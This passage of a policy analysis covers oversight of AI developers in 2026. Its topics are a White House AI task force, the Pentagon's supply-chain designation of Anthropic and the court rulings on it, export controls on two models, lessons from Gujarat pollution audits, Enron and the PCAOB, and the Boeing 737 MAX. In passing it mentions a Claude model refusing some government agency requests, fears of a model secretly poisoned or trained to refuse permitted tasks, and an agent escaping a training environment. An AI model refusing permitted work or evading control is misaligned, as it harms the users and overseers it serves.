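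Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Trump can dismiss all of these officials except Vance, who is elected. The outside participants are former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

The Force's job is to coordinate policy and keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. The White House has not published the Force's charter, but *The Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* obtained a copy. As summarised in UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, the charter covers threats to biological security, water, energy, finance and other essential services. Members may also consider whether the law should require developers to report security breaches, hacking and attempts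 to bypass a model's safeguards, possibly through automatic alerts.

Such a duty would fill an important gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic have so far largely decided for themselves when to disclose their agents' attacks. But the Force can only recommend it. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that nothing released by early October gave the Force stated authority or a role in enforcing the White House accord. By December the Force was setting deadlines for the accord's signatories, but still without penalties. Lori Trahan, the Democrat working on the FRONTIER Act, objected that a task force cannot replace legislation.

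Clayton has said that the Force will examine existing law and what Congress might add. He pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve, which worked with the financial industry to develop ways of managing risk. Those regulators could punish firms that ignored the results, and the Federal Reserve's governors still have some protection from dismissal. The Force has no power to punish firms, and its members have no protection from dismissal.

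Its arrival may also reduce CAISSI's influence. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that intelligence agencies want a larger role in evaluating advanced models. The agencies have expertise in cyberattacks and weapons, and developers may trust them with secrets. But they classify much of their work, so moving evaluations to them could leave the public with even fewer results.

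The Force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, threats to civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation. Counted from the announcement, that deadline is 1 February 2027, about a month after the new Congress meets. Trump can decide how much of the report to publish, though Democratic-led committees could subpoena the Force's members if he withheld it.

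As of early December 2026, the legal protections for inspectors general and FTC commissioners have *failed*. CAISSI has also *failed* as a public check, because developers never had to obey it and it stopped publishing safety reports on their models. The FTC's inquiry, the incoming Congress and the Super Intelligence Force are *untested*.

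## The Pentagon dispute and the export controls on Anthropic

A president does not need a specialised AI agency to pressure a developer. In 2026 the Trump administration twice used general procurement and trade powers against Anthropic, none of which Congress had written with AI safety in mind. In February the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to make the company drop limits on military use of its Claude models. In June the government restricted two newer models, Mythos and Fable, until the company added safeguards.

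### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. By July 2025 the company had a top-secret clearance and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Military customers could use Claude for some work that Anthropic prohibited for other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but they had to agree not to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

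Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms. The immediate disagreement was about who should set the limits, since the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic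 as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would ban Claude by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

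Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

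Agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury, the State Department and the government's personnel office ordered an end to their use of Claude. The day after Trump's post, even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is nominally independent, refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. Anthropic could have afforded to lose the contract, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but the designation made refusal much more expensive.

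### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 to keep sabotaged components out of sensitive military systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, instead refers to "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The administrative-law blog Notice & Comment describes the 2018 power as rarely used.

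Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue twice. On 9 March it petitioned that court and filed a separate suit in San Francisco, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
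| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Blocks this designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on commercial dealings | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it |

### The San Francisco ruling

Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her preliminary injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed but complied with the injunction and did not seek an emergency stay.

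The Pentagon also had to produce the record behind its decision. The entire rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic. The memo was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Under the Pentagon's own rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters did not.

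Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then emphasised the risk that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The remaining difference was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic. Michael had linked this distrust to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

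Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also held that openly insisting on contract terms is not the covert sabotage that the 2010 law addresses. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority.

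### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more reluctant to intervene. In April, it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI procurement during a war. The judges did agree to decide the case quickly (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). In May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy Claude (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

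In September the majority held that a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, who noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design a model to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions and said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the San Francisco case.

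Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for a blacklist, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict, because a company can manipulate a product without being an adversary. The majority's concern has some technical basis. Training affects what a model will refuse to do, and tests cannot prove that the model has no hidden tendencies. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If trained refusals are enough to create a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon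 can choose which of many suppliers to designate.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They warned that developers cannot keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

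Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. A developer that speaks openly about risk may therefore give the government arguments to use against it.

On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. These were the latest reported developments as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its own work and from its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use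 Claude.

### What the courts could check

Federal judges have the job security that the inspectors general and commissioners lacked. They serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, so Lin could rule against the president without risking her job. She could also make the government explain its decision. The government filed the whole record publicly, so outsiders could compare the Pentagon's stated reasons with its emails and deadlines.

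However, Anthropic's protection depended heavily on which court heard the claim. Lin granted temporary relief in 17 days, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide whether the other designation was lawful and left it in force in the meantime. In early March the Pentagon had given its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so even a win in September would have come after the deadline.

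The courts did not have to decide whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, which would have freed it from Anthropic's two limits without any designation. If Hegseth had quietly declined to renew the contract, retaliation would have been much harder to prove. His and Trump's posts were some of the best evidence against the government, so an official who wants to punish another developer now has good reason to say less publicly.

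### The export controls of June 2026

Relations had improved by April, when Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it. On 12 June the administration used export controls to restrict Mythos and Fable. It lifted the restrictions later that month, after Anthropic added safeguards.

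Export controls on commercial technology normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government require licences for exports that could harm national security. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a general rule. If a restriction covers foreign users, a developer that cannot verify every customer's nationality may have to withdraw the model from everyone. Export law can therefore work like a statutory power to stop an AI system, although Congress wrote it for another purpose.

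The export controls gave the government much stronger leverage than the voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409, because such controls can cut customers off from a model until the developer changes it. But export law mainly concerns who may receive a technology, so it is a poor tool for judging whether a model is safe. It offers no standard for testing a safeguard against misuse, and it is poorly suited to dangers inside a developer's own systems, such as an agent that escapes a training environment.

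Other developers could learn from the episode only if they knew what risk officials had identified, how officials had measured it and why the new safeguards were enough. The administration's testing framework could not serve as a standard because it was secret and still unfinished in June. Without published reasons, developers have to guess what would satisfy officials or negotiate with them privately.

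Courts have less power over export controls than over the Pentagon's designations. Lin's ruling rested partly on the statute usually used to challenge agency action, but Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from that statute. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, but a short restriction may end before a court decides them. Lin's first ruling took 17 days, about as long as the June restrictions could have lasted.

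### Elected officials and private limits

The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military operates. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Commanders also need to know that a supplier will not interfere during an operation. Michael claimed that under one proposal the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic for permission to make an exception, which could be dangerous in an emergency. Security threats can develop faster than Congress can pass a law, so the executive needs some freedom to act quickly.

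Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument for control by elected officials is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any such role beyond its two usage limits. The argument is weaker against a company that refuses in advance to sell for two purposes, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

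The phrase "all lawful uses" also does not settle whether the law is adequate. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, the military could obey the law and still use Claude in ways Congress never considered. Congress could decide the matter by setting its own limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits would bind every supplier, regardless of Amodei's or Hegseth's views.

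The main objection to broad executive discretion is that officials can use the same powers to protect the public, punish a critic or favour a competitor. Within five months, the government had called Anthropic a security risk, threatened to compel it to supply Claude, discussed working with it on Mythos and restricted that model's export. New evidence or a more capable model could justify some of these changes, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to danger or to their relationship with the company. At a hearing before Lin, the government's lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

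The two episodes also create conflicting incentives for developers. Anthropic had to add safeguards to free its models from export controls, but the D.C. Circuit later accepted built-in restrictions as evidence of a supply-chain risk. A developer that adds safeguards to satisfy export officials could therefore alarm military buyers.

### The government as customer and overseer

Government contracts can improve oversight. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use on military systems, and they can reject it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has no comparable power. A large customer can also demand security measures, incident reports or outside audits without waiting for Congress to pass a law. These terms would protect the public most if they also covered the models a company sells to everyone, not just special government versions.

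The same buying power can weaken safeguards. Hegseth's January instruction applied to all AI suppliers, so companies faced commercial as well as political pressure to drop their restrictions, since any that kept them risked losing business to one that didn't. Government contractors told Lin's court that they feared similar treatment, and 38 people from major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. Developers that depend on government contracts may be less willing to criticise policy or refuse a supposedly voluntary request.

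Depending on a developer can also make the government a less effective overseer. Even while calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth required it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. If an agency relies on a model for cyberdefence, blocking it would harm the agency's work as well as the developer. Officials may then be reluctant to look for serious faults or act on them.

Separating the people who buy models from those who test them would reduce this conflict. But if both groups answer to the president, he can still tell the testers to overlook a favoured supplier or investigate a critic. Congress and the courts are better placed to resist that pressure, though neither can test a new model as quickly as a specialised agency.

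The courts *weakened* as a check on the executive. Lin's injunction stopped the government-wide ban and the ban on commercial dealings, but the D.C. Circuit has so far let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from defence work. The June export controls *held* as a check on Anthropic, because the company added safeguards before the government lifted the controls. But the controls depended on officials' discretion, so neither the public nor Anthropic can be confident that the government would restrict a rival's equally dangerous model.

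## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Independent auditors could make oversight less dependent on officials' discretion, because a president cannot dismiss a private firm for an unwelcome finding, but the company that hired the firm can. In Illinois and under the White House accord, AI developers will choose and pay the auditors who judge them. Accountants and pollution auditors have worked this way for decades, and there is good evidence on how it affects their reports.

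### Factory audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. A team of four visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict: a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

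The factories hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that a proper audit of a typical textile factory would cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't act on them.

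The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
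- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% were above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

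Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements showed it. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. About 30% of factories filed no report in a given year, which could distort the comparison. When the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated reduction was 19 points.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and these firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, so better auditors did not cause the change.

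About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower in the factories under the new system than in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

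The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed a factory's behaviour mainly when they were likely to lead to a penalty.

The sample was too small to test each change separately. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but other things may have changed between the two years. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. A factory can still bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the readings, and an auditor chosen by the factory still has a reason to want a reputation for leniency even when someone does repeat them.

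They tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per factory and brings $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They also warn that over more than two years the people repeating the measurements might start to collude with the auditors.

### Why more inspections did little

The Gujarat regulator also sends its own inspectors to factories. In a second experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether more of these visits would reduce pollution. According to a summary of the same title by the research network J-PAL, 481 of the 960 heavily polluting factories in the sample got extra inspections. Each of the 481 was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. This more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly.

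The researchers attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. The extra visits went to factories at random, so they found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits did. When it chose for itself, the regulator inspected half the factories less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

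Assigning auditors at random helped in the first experiment because factories could no longer pick a friendly one, but choosing factories to inspect at random hurt in the second because inspectors could not use what they knew about which factories were dirty. The regulator's information was still poor, however, and honest audits are one way to improve it.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

American accounting has a much longer record, including one of the best-known failures of an auditor. Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts.

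In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. If Andersen had refused to approve the accounts, it would have risked losing both. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to stay. Soon afterwards, following a complaint from Enron, Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters. Bass, an in-house accounting expert, had objected to some of Enron's methods.

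Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as a federal investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients and collapsed. Only four large accounting firms remained, which makes it harder to threaten any of them with closure, and a penalty may deter less if everyone knows the authorities are afraid to impose it.

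Research from the time is mixed on whether consulting income compromised auditors, though it became the usual explanation for Andersen's failure. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail. Even without consulting, an audit fee of $25 million a year is a strong reason to keep a client happy, and the Gujarat auditors misreported for far less.

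### What Congress changed in 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing. They may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The Act also made this committee of independent directors, rather than executives, responsible for hiring the auditor and setting its pay. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years.

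The Act also ended the profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least once every three years. It can fine firms and bar them from auditing listed companies. It is funded mostly by fees from public companies and brokers, so it does not depend on Congress for money. The SEC, which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves the board's budget and rules.

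Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. Changing only the partner in charge leaves the audit firm with the same reason to keep the client. Audit committees help because their members have less to gain from flattering accounts than the executives who prepared them. But the committees are still part of the company, and as Nvidia's board showed, independent directors can give way when the share price falls.

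### Do inspections improve audits?

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares two groups of foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States: those the PCAOB could inspect and those it could not. Some governments, including China's, did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. This comparison is better evidence than one of audits before and after 2002, because Enron's collapse changed many things at once. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Lamoreaux found no such differences between the two groups before inspections began.

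*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) examines how investors responded instead. Inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. Share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news after its auditor came under the new regime, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study measured fraud directly, but they used different methods and both suggest that inspecting auditors helps even if clients still pay them.

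China's resistance also shows that inspectors can gain access when refusing them would shut companies out of a market. The Chinese government had refused to give the PCAOB full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. China gave way only when its companies were about to lose access to American investors, and the PCAOB gained full access for the first time in 2022.

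Inspections still find many poor audits. The PCAOB's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, and the rate across all audits is probably lower because inspectors concentrate on risky ones.

Audit firms also have reason to find out where inspectors will look. KPMG, one of the four large firms, hired former PCAOB employees and used confidential lists of upcoming inspections to improve its files in advance. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. In Gujarat, by contrast, the repeat visits came without notice.

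| | Gujarat audits, old system | Gujarat audits, new system | US company audits since 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An auditor whom the factory chooses and pays | A randomly assigned auditor with pay from a central fund; colleges repeat some readings | An auditor whom the company chooses and pays; the PCAOB inspects some audits |
| What they can see | The factory and its emissions, on scheduled visits | The same, plus unannounced repeat visits | The company's books; the PCAOB sees the auditor's files |
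| What they can stop | Nothing; the regulator can close the factory | The same | An auditor can refuse to approve the accounts; the PCAOB can bar an auditor |
| Who can remove them or rewrite the rules | The factory can change its auditor; the court and regulator set the rules | The factory cannot change its auditor | The company can change its auditor; the SEC can replace the PCAOB's members and must approve its rules |

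### Political pressure on the PCAOB

Beckstead and Watts, a small accounting firm in Nevada, and an advocacy group sued the PCAOB after its inspectors criticised the firm's audits. The SEC could dismiss PCAOB members only for serious misconduct or neglect, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for similar causes. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board. The Court struck down the PCAOB members' protection but left the board and its powers in place.

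The SEC has since changed the PCAOB's leaders under presidents of both parties. It appointed five new board members in December 2017, under President Trump, and dismissed the board's chairman in 2021, under President Biden. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, which gives him more influence over who runs the board that inspects auditors.

In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC. The House passed the plan in May as part of a large budget bill, which could get through the Senate with a simple majority. In June, the Senate's parliamentarian advised that the plan did not qualify for this procedure and would need 60 votes, so its supporters dropped it. The PCAOB survived because repealing part of a statute is hard, and *R* in the earlier arithmetic represents that difficulty.

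Changing the people in charge was much easier. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis as the PCAOB's chairman, along with three other new members. Logothetis worked for 40 years at EY, one of the four large firms, and retired in 2019. He knows how audits work, but he now oversees former colleagues and competitors.

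The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the PCAOB, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chairman's pay by 52%. Atkins called the fee that funds the PCAOB a tax on public companies and said that regulators must avoid excessive burdens on business. By 23 November the board had approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, as Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. If the SEC agrees, the budget will have fallen by about 12% in two years.

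The board has also proposed to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, Cohn (2026) wrote in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. Audits are meant to protect investors, but investors are much less organised than the audit firms.

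Some of the PCAOB's enforcement work may move to the SEC, which set up its own group on auditor misconduct in March 2026. The SEC has not announced such a transfer, but *Reading Between the Lines* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests that the new group may point to one. A reasonable argument for a transfer is that the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant said that firms drag them out to delay bad publicity. However, the SEC's staff shrank by 18% in 2025, according to a government report described in *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump* (PYMNTS, 2026).

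The PCAOB is still enforcing its rules. On 10 November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including the Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). The aim is to strengthen its investigations, according to Prickett (2026) in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*. Auditors continue to challenge its authority. A week before the reorganisation, three accountants based in Southeast Asia sued over orders to travel to Washington at their own expense (Perera, 2026, *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority*).

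### Lessons for AI audits

The clearest lesson from Gujarat is that the audited company should neither choose nor pay its auditor. A state could keep a list of qualified AI auditors, assign one to each developer and pay them from a levy on the industry. This would go further than auditor independence rules such as California's, which limit an auditor's other ties to its client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at a frontier developer. The main difficulty is that few firms have the skills, and some of those may already work for the developer or a rival.

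Government testers could then repeat part of each auditor's work. Auditors could be assigned at random, as in Gujarat, but the testers should be free to follow up warnings, such as a series of unexplained security incidents. Keeping some checks random would limit political misuse of that freedom.

Re-checking would also be less effective in such a small industry. Suppose an auditor falsifies its report on every client, and each report has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked. The chance that at least one false report is re-checked is 89% with ten clients but only 36% with two. An AI regulator would therefore need to re-check a much larger share of reports, which should be affordable with only a handful of developers.

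Accounting and pollution control also have broad agreement on what to measure, which AI safety lacks. The Gujarat limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures. American accountants work from detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, though Enron exploited gaps in them. No comparable rule sets how likely a model must be to help someone make a biological weapon before it counts as unsafe.

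Two honest teams can also reach different results on the same model if one finds a better way to draw out its abilities. If a regulator paid AI auditors according to how closely they agreed with each other, they might stick to standard tests and avoid looking for new dangers. Paying for accuracy would work better for plain facts, such as whether the developer tested the version it released, kept complete security logs or limited access to the model's weights as it claimed. Auditors could then report their judgements about danger separately and say how confident they are, as proposals such as AI Assurance Levels encourage.

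Accounting is also a poor model for deciding when to act. According to Umesh, the PCAOB's new plan directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That may be a sensible use of a smaller budget when investors can sue to recover their losses. But an AI regulator that waited for demonstrable damage could be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Financial auditors also have an advantage over auditors of AI developers, because a listed company must file audited accounts every year and an auditor's refusal to approve them can cut it off from investors. No law yet requires a frontier developer to get an auditor's approval before it releases a model.

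Audits that factories in Gujarat bought for themselves *failed*, as did Andersen's audits of Enron. The new Gujarat system *held* for the two years of the experiment. As of early December 2026, the PCAOB has *weakened*. It still inspects and punishes auditors, but it has less money, and the SEC can replace its members at will.

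## Boeing and delegated aircraft certification

Unlike an AI model, a new American airliner needs government approval before it can be sold. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design and can ground the aircraft later. Even so, the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX with a flaw that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the FAA.

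### How delegation works

The law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, known in Boeing's case as authorised representatives. They stay on the company's payroll while checking, on the FAA's behalf, whether a part or system meets the agency's rules. The FAA then reviews their work, concentrating on the riskiest items, and issues a type certificate, its approval of the design.

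The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that regulators around the world delegate certification work because they have limited staff and because a manufacturer's engineers know its products better than outsiders do. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that doing all the work itself would require the agency to hire about 10,000 more employees and would cost another $1.8 billion.

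In 2005 the FAA expanded delegation of certification work to whole organisations, intending to hand over well-understood, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones. But company employees came to do more than 90% of the certification work on many projects. For the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. Between those dates, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked an effective way to determine how many staff it needed to oversee such organisations, or where the risks were.

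Congress went further in the FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018. Once the FAA had approved a company's procedures manual, the Act required it to delegate every function in the manual in full, unless a later inspection or investigation gave it a safety reason not to. The first 737 MAX crash came 24 days after President Trump signed the Act. The Act was too late to affect the aircraft's certification, but it shows that Congress still thought the FAA was delegating too slowly.

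### MCAS and what the FAA knew

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It updated the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, with larger engines in a different position. This change made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets oncoming air.

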